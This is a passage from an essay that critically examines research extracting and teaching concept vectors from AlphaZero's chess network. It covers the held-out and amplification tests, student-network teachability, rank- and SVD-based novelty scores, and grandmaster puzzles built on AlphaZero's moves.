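| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings, general | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Openings, by line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

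Most of these scores are far above the 50 percent expected by chance. The large number of weights does not fully explain them, since layer 20 has only 64 activations and its vectors for pieces still satisfy 98 percent of the held-out inequalities.

The real level of chance may be somewhat above one half, because a tie satisfies the inequality and so counts as a success. The network replaces negative numbers with zero, so many activations are zero in any given position. If a sparse vector relies on a few activations that are zero on both sides of a comparison, both sides score zero and tie. A vector of all zeros would get a perfect score. The reported percentages do not separate ties from clear successes.

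Success on openings is probably the least informative result, because each opening leaves pawns and pieces in a characteristic arrangement that a few squares can be enough to identify. The themes in the Strategic Test Suite are closer to what the team hoped to discover, since they concern plans. But their score of 0.92 at layer 19 has a standard error of 0.09, so the difference between it and the scores for pieces or openings is uncertain.

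The Stockfish concepts are the weakest group. The vector for the difference in middlegame pawn scores was right only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Ignoring ties, reversing its sign would have raised its score to 70 percent. This problem could be detected only because the positions were labelled. Either the test set was so small that the result was bad luck, or the optimisation had found something that correlated positively with the concept in the training positions and negatively in the test positions.

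### How many examples a vector needs

The team then varied the number of examples, repeating each test with ten random seeds. For pieces, Schut reports that as few as ten examples often brought a vector close to its accuracy with the full set. Results for the Strategic Test Suite were similar.

This is what one would expect, even in a layer with 16,384 activations, if a few activations already track the concept closely and the optimisation only has to find them. Each example rules out about half of the remaining activations that match by accident, while an activation that follows the concept matches in every comparison.

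Vectors in layer 20, at the start of the value head, did somewhat worse with pieces than those in the policy head. Schut suggests that a network may no longer need to distinguish every type of piece if it only has to estimate the result. For instance, it might record that a player has a bishop or a knight without recording which.

These results are encouraging for a method that has to work with few examples, but they don't quite match how the team used it. Ten examples of a bishop come from ten different positions, in which everything else on the board varies, whereas a discovered vector comes from a single position, and all of its comparisons share most of the board. This makes the evidence much weaker, because any detail that stays constant along the chosen line and happens to change in the alternative lines will fit as well as the concept does.

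Another experiment in the thesis shows what happens when two features always appear together. Schut built artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes, trained image-recognition networks on them, and computed concept activation vectors for the colours, shapes and textures. Colours and shapes varied independently in one version of the pictures, while only triangles could be red in another. The more strongly red was associated with triangles, the more similar their vectors became. Where only triangles could be red, shifting activations along the vector for "red" also had more effect on the network's recognition of striped triangles, a category not defined by colour.

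A held-out test would not reveal this, because the held-out pictures contain the same association. Similarly, a certain pawn structure in AlphaZero's games may nearly always occur with a certain placement of the rooks, so a vector found from those games could represent either or both.

### Amplifying a concept

To check whether AlphaZero uses the concepts that the vectors detect, the team pushed the network's activations along a vector and observed whether its choice of moves changed. They replaced the activations z with

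$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, α is between 0 and 1, and β controls the size of the push. The ratio of lengths makes the push proportional to the activations, whatever the size of v. The team chose β = 0.01 by cross-validation, which means trying values on some of the data and checking them on the rest.

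Suppose z is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and v is (0, 2), which has a length of 2. With α = 0.5, the first term halves the activations to (1.5, 2). The second term adds 0.0125 times v, or (0, 0.025). The result is (1.5, 2.025), so the concept contributes little compared with the original activations.

The test used the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme and a set of accepted moves for each position. The network solved a puzzle if, without using search, it gave the highest probability to an accepted move. If it solved 80 puzzles of a theme before the push and 84 after it, the team would record a 5 percent improvement.

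Amplifying a concept vector could improve the network's performance on puzzles that require the concept. The team tried this at layers 18, 19 and 23, and grouped the vectors by their accuracy on held-out inequalities. Schut reports that the most accurate vectors produced the largest improvements. A vector that can be used to detect a concept in new positions is therefore also more likely to steer the network towards the right move.

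The formula adds the concept, but it also shrinks the original activations. The shrinking alone could change the network's choice, because later layers add constants that do not shrink. Comparing accurate and inaccurate vectors helps separate these effects, since the shrinking is the same for every vector at a given α. If accurate vectors help more, some of the benefit must come from their direction, unless their puzzles left more room for improvement.

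The result is stronger evidence at layers 18 and 19 than at layer 23. The only step after layer 23 consists of weighted sums and constants, so adding a vector there gives the same moves a bonus in every position, and only the overall size of the bonus varies. A fixed preference for certain moves might help AlphaZero solve more puzzles of one theme without anything that a chess player would call understanding. A vector added at layer 19 still passes through a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, so its effect can depend on the position.

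For the same reason, a vector in one layer usually has no exact equivalent in the next. Schut proves that adding a fixed vector in one layer can match adding a fixed vector in another for all inputs only if the calculation between them is linear, apart from a periodic component. A step that replaces negative numbers with zero does not meet this condition, because adding 1 to an input of 3 raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at zero. Vectors from layers 19 and 23 may therefore have different effects even if they come from the same position and lines.

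### Concepts without labels

The experiments on known concepts show that the optimisation can find meaningful directions in AlphaZero when the examples are good. They can't show that any particular discovered vector is meaningful, because both tests need information that isn't available for an unknown concept.

The held-out test requires labels showing which new positions contain the concept. An unlabelled vector comes with no such labels, so the only available criterion is the vector itself. A new position counts as an example, or prototype, if its chosen and subpar lines satisfy the vector's inequalities, which leaves no way to check whether the classification is wrong. Finding prototypes is not impressive in itself, because even a meaningless vector would have some. If each of five inequalities had an even chance of holding, one position in 32 would satisfy all five by chance, and more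 would if an inequality holding at one depth made the next more likely to hold.

Amplification has a similar problem. The accepted moves in the Strategic Test Suite came from outside AlphaZero, but for an unknown concept, the best available answer is the move AlphaZero prefers, and the comparison that produced the vector already used that preference. Amplifying the vector could show that it affects AlphaZero's play, but no independent score would show whether the play had improved in the right way.

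The known concepts are also a selective sample. People can label a bishop, an opening or a vacated square because they are stable enough to recognise in many positions. If AlphaZero has ideas that depend on more specific combinations of circumstances, the network may encode them less simply, and fewer positions may contain them. The uneven Stockfish results show that even among labelled concepts, success with one does not reliably predict success with another.

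## Teachability: whether another network can learn the concept

An unknown concept has no labels, so Schut's team used a weaker network as a student to separate meaningful vectors from accidental ones. If a vector represents a unit of knowledge, studying some positions that exemplify it should help the student in other positions of the same kind. The team calls a concept teachable if this happens.

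### Prototypes

A position is a prototype of a dynamic concept if its chosen rollout scores at least as high as its subpar rollout on the concept's vector at every depth. Schut writes that the team looked for prototypes by sampling 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, running the search on each, and keeping those that met this condition. Suppose the chosen rollout scores 3, 4, 2, 5 and 5, and the subpar rollout scores 2, 4, 1, 3 and 6. The tie at the second depth is acceptable, but the position fails because the subpar rollout scores higher at the fifth. Static concepts have no rollouts to compare, so the team took the 2.5 percent of positions with the highest scores, or 750 out of 30,000.

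A prototype has to meet a lower standard than the position that produced the vector, because the team compares the chosen line in a prototype with only one rival line. If each of five inequalities had an even chance of holding, a meaningless vector would still have about 940 prototypes among the 30,000 positions, enough for a lesson. Schut and her co-authors argue that a vector's prototypes share a plan because the vector came from games in which AlphaZero carried out similar plans, but this has to be tested by what a student learns from the prototypes.

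### The student and its lesson

A network can't learn chess from a few prototypes, so the student must already be able to play. The team chose the student from earlier checkpoints of AlphaZero. They measured how often each checkpoint's policy and the final network's policy ranked the same move first, without search. The student is the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network on less than 20 percent of the prototypes, which means at most nine out of 50. This gives the strongest available player that still misses most of the moves.

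The team then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the student's policy π_s to reduce its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's policy π_t. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero if they are identical. For one position, it is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_s(a)}$$

where the sum covers every move a. Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.58. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.19, but the student still prefers the second move, so the two networks still disagree. At 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.09 and they agree.

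The student network is trained only on a set of positions and the teacher's move probabilities for them. It isn't given the concept vector, the rollouts or the result of the search, so any concept it learns must come from patterns shared across these positions and probabilities.

### Results with concept and random positions

AlphaZero's final network is much stronger than the student, so almost any lesson from it should help. To find out whether the choice of positions matters, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, restricted to positions with meaningful plans. In an appendix to the preprint, they describe selecting the control positions with a random vector in place of the concept vector. This control is useful because it shows what a student can learn from the prototypes of a vector that represents no particular concept.

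The team tested both kinds of student on held-out prototypes and on random positions. Students trained on prototypes of the same concept improved significantly more on both tests than the control students, which were trained on random positions. The prototype-trained students also improved faster on the held-out prototypes.

The PNAS article estimates that AlphaZero would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training to make the progress that students made in 50 epochs (passes through a small set of prototypes). The upper figure in the preprint was 100,000. Schut's thesis plots the students' progress for six concepts, all with a student taken from iteration 16,000. After training, the students played the prototypes as well as checkpoints from between iterations 64,000 and 256,000 did.

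The student improved a lot with little training, but it only had to copy a fully trained teacher's moves, whereas self-play had to discover them. It also caught up with the later checkpoints only on one concept's prototypes, which doesn't make it as strong a player overall.

After 16,000 steps, the network McGrath's team studied still lacked much ordinary chess knowledge. If the student started at a similar stage, some of its progress on the prototypes may have come from learning to count material or protect its king.

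### Why 97.6 percent of the candidates were removed

This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate vectors. Schut and her co-authors attribute this to the rule for choosing a student rather than to students trying and failing to learn. The rule requires less than 20 percent agreement before any teaching takes place. A later test for novelty removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors.

An untrained network would disagree with AlphaZero almost everywhere, so the rule can exclude a vector only because the student must also be competent at chess. The rule excludes a vector if a reasonably competent early checkpoint already chooses AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the prototypes, even if a student could easily have learned the rest. It therefore selects for positions where an early network usually misses AlphaZero's move. This is sensible in a search for advanced ideas, but the 97.6 percent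 does not measure how many concepts proved unteachable.

Vectors that apply to only one position would also fail before any teaching, because they have no other prototypes to teach or test with. The single figure doesn't separate these vectors from those whose prototypes were too easy.

Selecting students for low agreement could exaggerate some students' progress, because the team's formula measures agreement on the test prototypes, the same positions later used to measure progress. With 50 test positions, a checkpoint whose true rate of agreement was 25 percent would score below 20 percent about one time in six. Some of the surviving vectors therefore probably have low starting scores by chance. The control students provide some protection, because they start from the same checkpoint and are tested on the same positions.

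### Better lessons or a shared concept

Schut interprets a student's progress on held-out prototypes as learning to apply the concept, and its progress on random positions as learning to play better in general. But training on prototypes improved both more than training on random positions did. The student's better results on held-out prototypes may therefore reflect general improvement, and don't show that it learned the concept.

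Prototypes might teach the student more than random positions simply because it gets more of them wrong. A student learns most from positions where it disagrees with the teacher, and the team selected concepts whose prototypes the student usually got wrong. If the student agrees with the teacher on 15 of 100 prototypes and 40 of 100 random positions, for example, it gets 85 corrections from the prototypes and 60 from the random positions. The extra corrections could help the student even if the prototypes had nothing else in common.

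To isolate the effect of the concept, we would have to subtract this general advantage. Suppose that students taught with prototypes reach 50 percent agreement on held-out prototypes, compared with 30 percent for the control students, and that the figures on random positions are 45 and 35 percent. Prototype training then raises agreement by 20 points on prototypes and 10 points on random positions, so 10 points are specific to the concept.

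In the preprint, the student improved less on random positions than on prototypes, which is some evidence of a specific effect. However, the student started below 20 percent on the prototypes by design, so it may have had more room to improve there.

The authors also argue that the student can't simply have memorised the answers, because they tested it on positions it had not seen in training. This rules out literal memorisation, but a random split can put positions from the same game in both the training set and the test set. If the 30,000 positions came from the 1,308 games in which the team looked for concepts, each game supplied about 23 on average. Two positions a few moves apart may have most of the same pieces, the same plan and even the same best move, so a student trained on one could succeed on the other by recognising the position. Assigning whole games to one set or the other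 would prevent this.

Another experiment in the thesis comes closer to showing whether students learn the concept itself or just benefit from good training positions. Schut and her co-authors had built a graph linking concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. For each of two concepts, they trained students on its prototypes, then tested them on five linked concepts and five unlinked ones. Because some concepts may be easier to learn than others, they compared the results on each group with those of a student trained on random positions. The benefit of prototype training was significantly greater for the linked concepts.

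The result suggests that students learn something specific to the kind of position, because prototypes that were only better general lessons should have helped about equally with both groups. It doesn't show that students learn the concept itself, because the graph links concepts that occur in the same positions. Linked concepts may share a pawn structure or an opening, and knowing how to play either would also help.

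A stronger test would train separate students on the prototypes of several unlinked concepts, and others on control positions that are equally difficult for the student network. Every student would then be tested on every concept, using positions from games that weren't used in training. If concepts transfer, each student should do best on the concept it was trained on. If prototypes are just good exercises, students trained on them should do about equally well on all the concepts, and no better than students trained on the control positions.

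### First moves and plans

Even if a student learned something specific, the test would not show that it had learned a plan, because a dynamic concept is supposed to motivate a sequence of moves and the team compare only the first. A student could learn to play the queen's retreat to c1 because it has seen similar retreats score well, then bring the queen straight back.

The team were stricter with people than with the student network. According to the preprint's appendix, they counted a correct move as wrong if a grandmaster gave the wrong reasons for it. They also describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's first move but missed finer points of the plan. A network can't explain its choice, but researchers could follow AlphaZero's line and check whether the student also finds the later moves. This would be a much harder test, because a student with an independent 60 percent chance of finding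 each move would find all five of its moves in a ten-move line only about 8 percent of the time.

Agreement with the teacher's moves can also underestimate what a student has learned, because the student gets no credit for choosing a different but equally good move. Agreement shows only whether the student has become more like its teacher. Whether it has improved could be tested by measuring how much value it gives up with each move.

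### Networks as stand-ins for people

The student is an earlier version of the teacher, AlphaZero, with the same architecture and input. Further training had already turned this network into one that plays AlphaZero's moves, so the student could almost certainly represent any concept the teacher does. The experiment tests whether a few prototypes are enough to teach it to play those moves, at least in similar positions.

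People may find different concepts easy to learn than a network does. The student network can adjust its parameters slightly in response to every example, over 50 passes, and pick up a regularity spread across thousands of activations. A grandmaster sees only a few puzzles and has to work out what they have in common. But a grandmaster can also study AlphaZero's full line and draw on years of experience, and so might learn from four puzzles something that a network would need many more to learn.

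Schut accepts that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching a person, and lists this as a possible confounder in the study of grandmasters. The team use teachability to narrow down the candidate concepts because tests on people are expensive, and they screened the prototypes further before showing them to grandmasters. The filter therefore only has to select concepts that people are more likely to learn.

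Every concept the grandmasters studied had passed the teachability filter, so we can't tell from their results whether concepts that failed it would have been harder for them to learn. Including some of the rejected concepts would have tested this, but would have taken more of the grandmasters' time. An easier check would be to use a student network with a different architecture, or one trained on human games. If it could learn the same concepts from the same prototypes, there would be less reason to think that learning them depends on the student being an earlier version of AlphaZero.

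## Novelty: in what sense the concepts are unknown to humans

A student network can learn a concept that every club player knows, so passing the teachability test does not show that a concept is in M−H, the knowledge only the machine has. Schut and colleagues also need evidence that people don't know the concept. "Unknown" could mean that the idea doesn't appear in human games, that the chess literature has no name for it, that grandmasters don't use it at the board, or that people couldn't learn it without the machine.

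An idea can be unknown in one of these senses and familiar in another. The bishop and knight checkmate has a name and textbooks teach it, but it hardly ever occurs in games. Players were preventing their opponents' plans long before Aron Nimzowitsch popularised the word "prophylaxis" in the 1920s. A grandmaster can know an idea well and still overlook it when familiar principles favour another move. And an idea that nobody has today might occur to someone next year without help from a computer.

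Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the person who has it, and historical novelty, where nobody has had it before. Since H stands for the knowledge of the whole chess community, M−H requires historical novelty. If four grandmasters miss a move, that shows at most that the idea is new to them. A large collection of games is better evidence of what the community knows.

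The team use two filters for novelty. A disagreement filter keeps only positions in which late training changed AlphaZero's preferred move, which makes it more likely that grandmasters don't use the idea but doesn't test whether they do. A novelty score measures how much better a concept vector fits AlphaZero's games than human games, so it addresses whether the concept is absent from human games. Neither filter tests whether people already have a name for the concept or could learn it unaided.

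### Positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

Before the search for vectors, a disagreement filter compares the policies of two versions of AlphaZero from the final stages of training, 75 Elo points apart, and keeps the positions where they rank different moves first. Schut adds that the stronger version also had to evaluate the two moves differently. For example, if it valued its own move at 0.15 and the weaker version's move at 0.14, the disagreement would hardly matter, but values of 0.15 and −0.05 would suggest that it had learned something. About three positions per game passed.

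The paper compares this to contrastive decoding, a language-model technique that favours words to which a strong model gives much higher probability than a weak one does. Both versions of AlphaZero were stronger than the best human players, so an idea that only the later version has is more likely to be beyond human knowledge.

The filter only makes it more likely that a concept is unknown to humans. AlphaZero is superhuman when its network is combined with search, but the filter compares the policies alone. The weaker policy could miss a move that both its own search and a grandmaster would find. A program can also surpass the best humans overall while still learning things they have known for a century, such as the technique for a particular endgame.

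The filter may discard some concepts that are unknown to humans. If the weaker version had already learned such a concept, both versions would probably choose the same move, and the filter would remove the position. This doesn't matter if the aim is to find a few examples of M−H, but the surviving concepts can't show how large M−H is.

### Comparing the ranks

To compare AlphaZero's games with human games, the team took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and stacked the activations at each layer into a matrix with one row per position and one column per activation.

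The rank of such a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. A matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 2, because the last row is the sum of the other two. Schut and her co-authors informally treat rank as a proxy for the number of concepts. They used more positions than any layer has activations, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
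|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games at layer 19 (about 5 percent more) and 227 more at layer 23 (about 3.5 percent more). At layer 20, both sets of games span the maximum number of directions, so this comparison cannot reveal a difference. The team concentrated on the last layers because these tend to contain more complex concepts and have more influence on the choice of move, and searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the gap was largest.

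The gap might have nothing to do with concepts. AlphaZero's games are longer than human games, for instance, and a greater variety of positions could raise the rank at every later layer. But the authors note that human games have a slightly higher rank at the input, 730 compared with 728 for AlphaZero's. They conclude that something other than variety must explain the gap.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the rank of the input barely measures variety. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 combinations, but 32 are impossible because pawns never stand on the first or last row. The current position can therefore add at most 736 to the rank. The seven earlier positions in the input could have added thousands more, but ranks of about 730 suggest that they added little or nothing. If so, both sets were close to that limit of 736, and the rank could hardly have shown which was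 more varied.

Even below that limit, input rank ignores how features combine. Suppose one input number records whether White has a pawn on h5, and another whether the queens are off the board. One set of positions contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another also contains (1, 1). Both have rank 2. If a later layer keeps these numbers and adds a third that is 1 only when both features are present, the first set becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still has rank 2, but the second also contains (1, 1, 1) and has rank 3. AlphaZero's games could produce a higher rank in this way just by combining familiar features more often, even if they contained no idea that a chess player would call new.

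The ranks also don't determine how much the two sets overlap. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games must have at least 412 independent directions that human games lack. But the two ranks, 7,857 and 8,269, add up to 16,126, which is less than the layer's 16,384 dimensions, so AlphaZero's games could contain every direction found in human games or none of them, and human games might have thousands of directions that AlphaZero's games lack.

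Rank is an even rougher measure of the number of concepts. A direction that appears in one strange position adds as much to the rank as a direction that appears in thousands, and a different sample would probably contain different strange positions. The number of concepts may also exceed the rank if the network represents several concepts as overlapping directions.

### The novelty score

The novelty score applies to one concept vector at a time. It relies on a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix of activations as a product of three others:

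$$Z = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the activation space. The first accounts for as much as possible of the positions' activations, measured by the sum of squares. Each later column does the same for what the earlier ones leave over. Σ contains the sizes of these contributions, and U shows how they are distributed among the positions.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Two positions from human games have the activations (5, 0) and (0, 1), and two from AlphaZero's games have (3, 2) and (2, 3). In each human position only one activation is nonzero, and the first is larger than the second, so their basis is (1, 0), then (0, 1). In AlphaZero's positions both activations are large together, so their basis is (1, 1)/√2, then (1, −1)/√2.

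The score measures how well each basis can rebuild a concept vector v from its first k directions. If h stands for the human basis and a for AlphaZero's, it is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,b_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,b_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

where the b are the basis directions, and β and γ are the multiples of them that give the smallest errors. A positive score means that AlphaZero's basis rebuilds the vector better.

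For v = (1, 1) and k = 1, the closest multiple of the first human direction, (1, 0), is (1, 0) itself, which leaves (0, 1), an error of 1. AlphaZero's first direction, multiplied by √2, gives (1, 1) exactly, so its error is 0 and the score is 1. For v = (1, 0), the human error is 0. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's first direction is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of 0.5, so the score is −0.5.

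The team accepted a vector only if AlphaZero's basis rebuilt it with less error than the human basis at every value of k they tried. They used the same number of directions, k, for both sets of games, because using every available direction would have favoured the set with the higher rank. The rule works only if k is small enough to leave some error. In the example, both bases rebuild every vector perfectly at k = 2, so the errors would tie and even (1, 1) would be rejected.

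The published formulas, in both the article and the thesis, take the basis from the columns of U. This can't be right, because the rows are positions. A column of U therefore has 17,184 entries, one per position, while a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384 weights, one per activation. The calculation needs the columns of V, the right singular vectors, which have the same length as the concept vector. The error is probably only in the notation, since software could not subtract vectors of different lengths.

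The teachability filter kept 2.4 percent of the candidate vectors, and the novelty score then removed 27.1 percent of those. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 were teachable by the team's criterion, and 17 or 18 of those also counted as novel.

### What the novelty score compares

Because the directions in each basis are perpendicular, the score has a simpler form. It is the amount of the vector that lies along the k most prominent directions in AlphaZero's games, minus the amount that lies along the k most prominent directions in human games:

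$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot b_i^{a})^2-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot b_i^{h})^2$$

For v = (1, 1) and k = 1, this is 2 − 1 = 1, as before.

A vector that passes is therefore more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but it may still be present in human games. In the example, the human positions contain both directions needed to rebuild (1, 1), but one comes later in the human basis because it accounts for less of the activations. The rule also sets no minimum difference, so a vector passes even if AlphaZero's basis leaves 89 percent of it unexplained and the human basis leaves 90 percent.

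Such a difference can involve a familiar idea. Schut mentions that people studying AlphaZero's games had already noticed that it often advances the pawns at the edges of the board, with moves such as a4 and h4. An activation that responds to an advanced h-pawn would probably be more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. A concept vector that relied on this activation could then score as novel, even though chess players already understand the idea of advancing the h-pawn.

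Both bases consist of AlphaZero's activations. The human basis describes how the network responds to positions that people reached, so the score compares two kinds of positions rather than human knowledge with AlphaZero's. Players also know many things that seldom appear in their games. If both players see a trap, the one it threatens avoids it, and the game may not show that either saw it.

The novelty score might also make the opposite mistake and reject a vector for a new dynamic concept because the positions all look familiar. It evaluates positions one at a time, without comparing chosen and rejected lines. For example, a queen on c1 is common in human games, but AlphaZero's Qc1 is unusual because it is played in the middle of an attack and because of the plan that follows.

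Another problem is that every candidate vector came from AlphaZero's games. If a vector picked up some peculiarity of those games, that would help AlphaZero's basis reconstruct it, even if the concept itself were well known. This might partly explain why nearly three quarters of the teachable vectors passed. One check would be to use AlphaZero's games to find vectors for known concepts, such as the presence of a bishop or the themes in the Strategic Test Suite, and then score them. If most of these also passed, the score would be measuring where the vectors came from. Another check would be to run the whole search on grandmaster games and score the results.

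### Describing new ideas in old words

Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure of novelty over asking chess experts whether they recognise a concept, partly because they expected the experts' answers to be unreliable. Almost any advanced idea involves sacrifice, compensation or long-term weaknesses, all of which players know. They argue that an idea can still be new if it applies to particular arrangements of pieces that call for their own considerations. But any description has to use existing words, which refer to existing ideas, so it will make the concept look old, and a truly new concept might need a new term.

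Champion's discussion of machine learning in science supports part of this argument. Champion points out that people can have labels for a phenomenon without understanding it. Seismologists, for example, could label earthquakes as mainshocks and aftershocks and still need new ideas about how the two are related. Similarly, players who know the words "queen", "regroup" and "queenside" may not know when to abandon an attack and regroup. Champion also criticises accounts that count only a change in concepts as strong novelty, and argues that surprising results can be important too. On this view, a new connection between familiar chess ideas would be worth discovering even if it did not deserve a new name.

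If a familiar description is not evidence that a concept is old, we also can't treat the lack of a good description as evidence that it is new. A good description may be missing because the vector combines unrelated things, or because nobody has tried hard enough to describe it. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's moves new, but they were reacting to particular moves and plans, which can be surprising even when the principle behind them is known.

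The most direct evidence of whether grandmasters already use the concepts is how often they found AlphaZero's moves before seeing its solutions. Those scores can't show whether the grandmasters could have learned the concepts without AlphaZero. Testing that would require a comparison group of equally strong players who spent the same time on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

H is also changing. The 2019 book *Game Changer* analysed some of AlphaZero's recurring motifs, and researchers have since asked whether top players are adopting its ideas. If they are, recent grandmaster games already contain some of what people learned from AlphaZero, and the score may exclude a concept that was new to people when AlphaZero first played it. Comparing AlphaZero's games only with human games from before its release in 2017 would avoid this, but it would also label as unknown ideas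 that players have since learned.

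## What the discovered concepts look like on the board

Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts through puzzles they gave to a grandmaster. The grandmaster tried two before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions and got both wrong. They posed two more after the grandmaster had studied AlphaZero's lines.

### Provoking a pawn move

The first puzzle starts at move 9, when White must decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

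AlphaZero takes two moves to bring its bishop to e3 when it could have taken one, and Black uses the extra move to push a pawn from h7 to h6. The position after 10.Be3 is otherwise the same as the one after 9.Be3, with Black to play in both.

The pawn becomes important a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a diagonal from a black bishop to the white queen. White captures the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4) instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine points for seven.

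According to Schut and colleagues, White is better at the end of this line, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on h7. They explain that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White's new pawn on g4 is probably part of the reason, since it can advance to g5, where it would attack a pawn on h6 but not one on h7.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but players usually give up a queen for something immediate, such as checkmate. Here White keeps developing pieces and relies on a long-term advantage.

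*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an independent post on the chess site Lichess, gives a more ordinary reason for 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push a pawn to f5, with a good position. The push to f5 is weaker if Black already has a pawn on h6. A player could therefore choose 9.Bg5 without considering the queen sacrifice, so finding the move doesn't show which idea led to it.

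### A sacrifice in front of White's own king

In the second puzzle, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 (21.Qd2). After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the move keeps Black's knight out of e4 and protects f4. The queen will also be better placed if White later pushes a pawn to b4, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural".

The push 26.b4 is unnatural because it gives away a pawn that shelters White's own king. In AlphaZero's line, White first advances pawns on the kingside and puts a rook on h3, then plays 26.b4. Black's queen takes the pawn with check, and the king moves into the corner. White gives up another pawn and a knight, and the rook moves from h3 to a3, where it drives the black queen back.

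By the end of the line, White has lost three pawns and a knight and made only two captures in return. Schut and colleagues still judge White to be better. They explain that b4 gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black.

The two later puzzles also have undramatic solutions. Both are bishop moves, 24.Bb3 for White in one and 22...Bc6 for Black in the other.

### One idea or several

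All four solutions are quiet moves, which neither capture nor give check. In the first two puzzles, the move also improves a piece's position and prepares a long-term sacrifice. But many strong plans fit that description and have little else in common.

In a fuller description, Schut's team say the concept seems to involve using tactical motifs to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and prophylactic purposes, often by improving the placement of the player's own pieces. This description seems broad enough to fit almost any good plan. The team warn that their explanation may not capture the concept's full depth, and concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

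The first two plans also differ. The queen sacrifice works because 9.Bg5 has provoked a weakness near Black's king. In the other puzzle, 21.Qd2 provokes no weakness, and b4 exposes White's own king. Both plans could still come from a single concept, but it would have to be more abstract than provoking a weakness.

The vector may detect something other than the sacrifices, because the preprint's rollouts contain only five or ten moves, counting both players' moves. In the first puzzle, the queen sacrifice is the ninth move, so a ten-move rollout includes it. In the second, b4 is the eleventh move, so if the team used these lengths here, they compared positions in which White was preparing b4 but none in which White had played it. The network's activations may already reflect the possibility of b4, or the vector may respond to something else that the two lines share.

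The grandmasters described ideas in the puzzles as "clever" and "very nice". They also found some positions very complicated, and one grandmaster thought a solution was hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's line. These comments are good evidence that the puzzles are difficult and interesting, but weaker evidence that puzzles grouped together share a concept, because the team never told the players which ones belonged together.

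A sorting task could test whether the players see the idea that a concept's puzzles share. Each grandmaster would receive eight puzzles with their solutions, four from each of two concepts, and try to sort them into the original groups. There are 35 ways to split eight puzzles into two groups of four, so a guess would succeed about 3 percent of the time. If several grandmasters found the right division, it would show that people can recognize the concepts, even if nobody could say what they were.

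### Leaving an attack and giving up material

The queen's retreat to c1 belongs to a different concept, for which Schut and colleagues do suggest a rough label: dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board. The regrouping gives Black time to improve the position and prepare for White's new plan, so a player has to know when it is worth abandoning an attack for it, which the label doesn't explain. They explain that Qc1 is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, but that is specific to this position, and a player would need a more general explanation to find the same idea in others.

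Another concept in the preprint is easier to put into words, but the grandmaster who studied it failed to learn it. The solutions to two of its puzzles are the pawn advances g4 and 18.a4, and AlphaZero prioritizes gaining space over keeping material. Any experienced player would understand this idea, since players often sacrifice a pawn to give their other pieces more room.

The hard part is judging how much material a given amount of space is worth. Suppose a player would give up a pawn for space in one position out of ten, and AlphaZero would do so in two, including every position where the player would. They can agree on the principle and still choose different moves in a tenth of all positions. A few puzzles may not be enough to show when the sacrifice is worth making. By contrast, the grandmaster who studied the concept behind 9.Bg5 did improve on it, although no one has a good name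 for it. With so few puzzles, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to distinguish between being able to name a concept and being able to use it.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. McGrath's team found that the network's implicit piece values ended up near the textbook ones. Both can be true because those values are averages over many positions. AlphaZero could value a queen at about nine points on average and still trade it for seven points' worth of pieces when the rest of the position justifies it.

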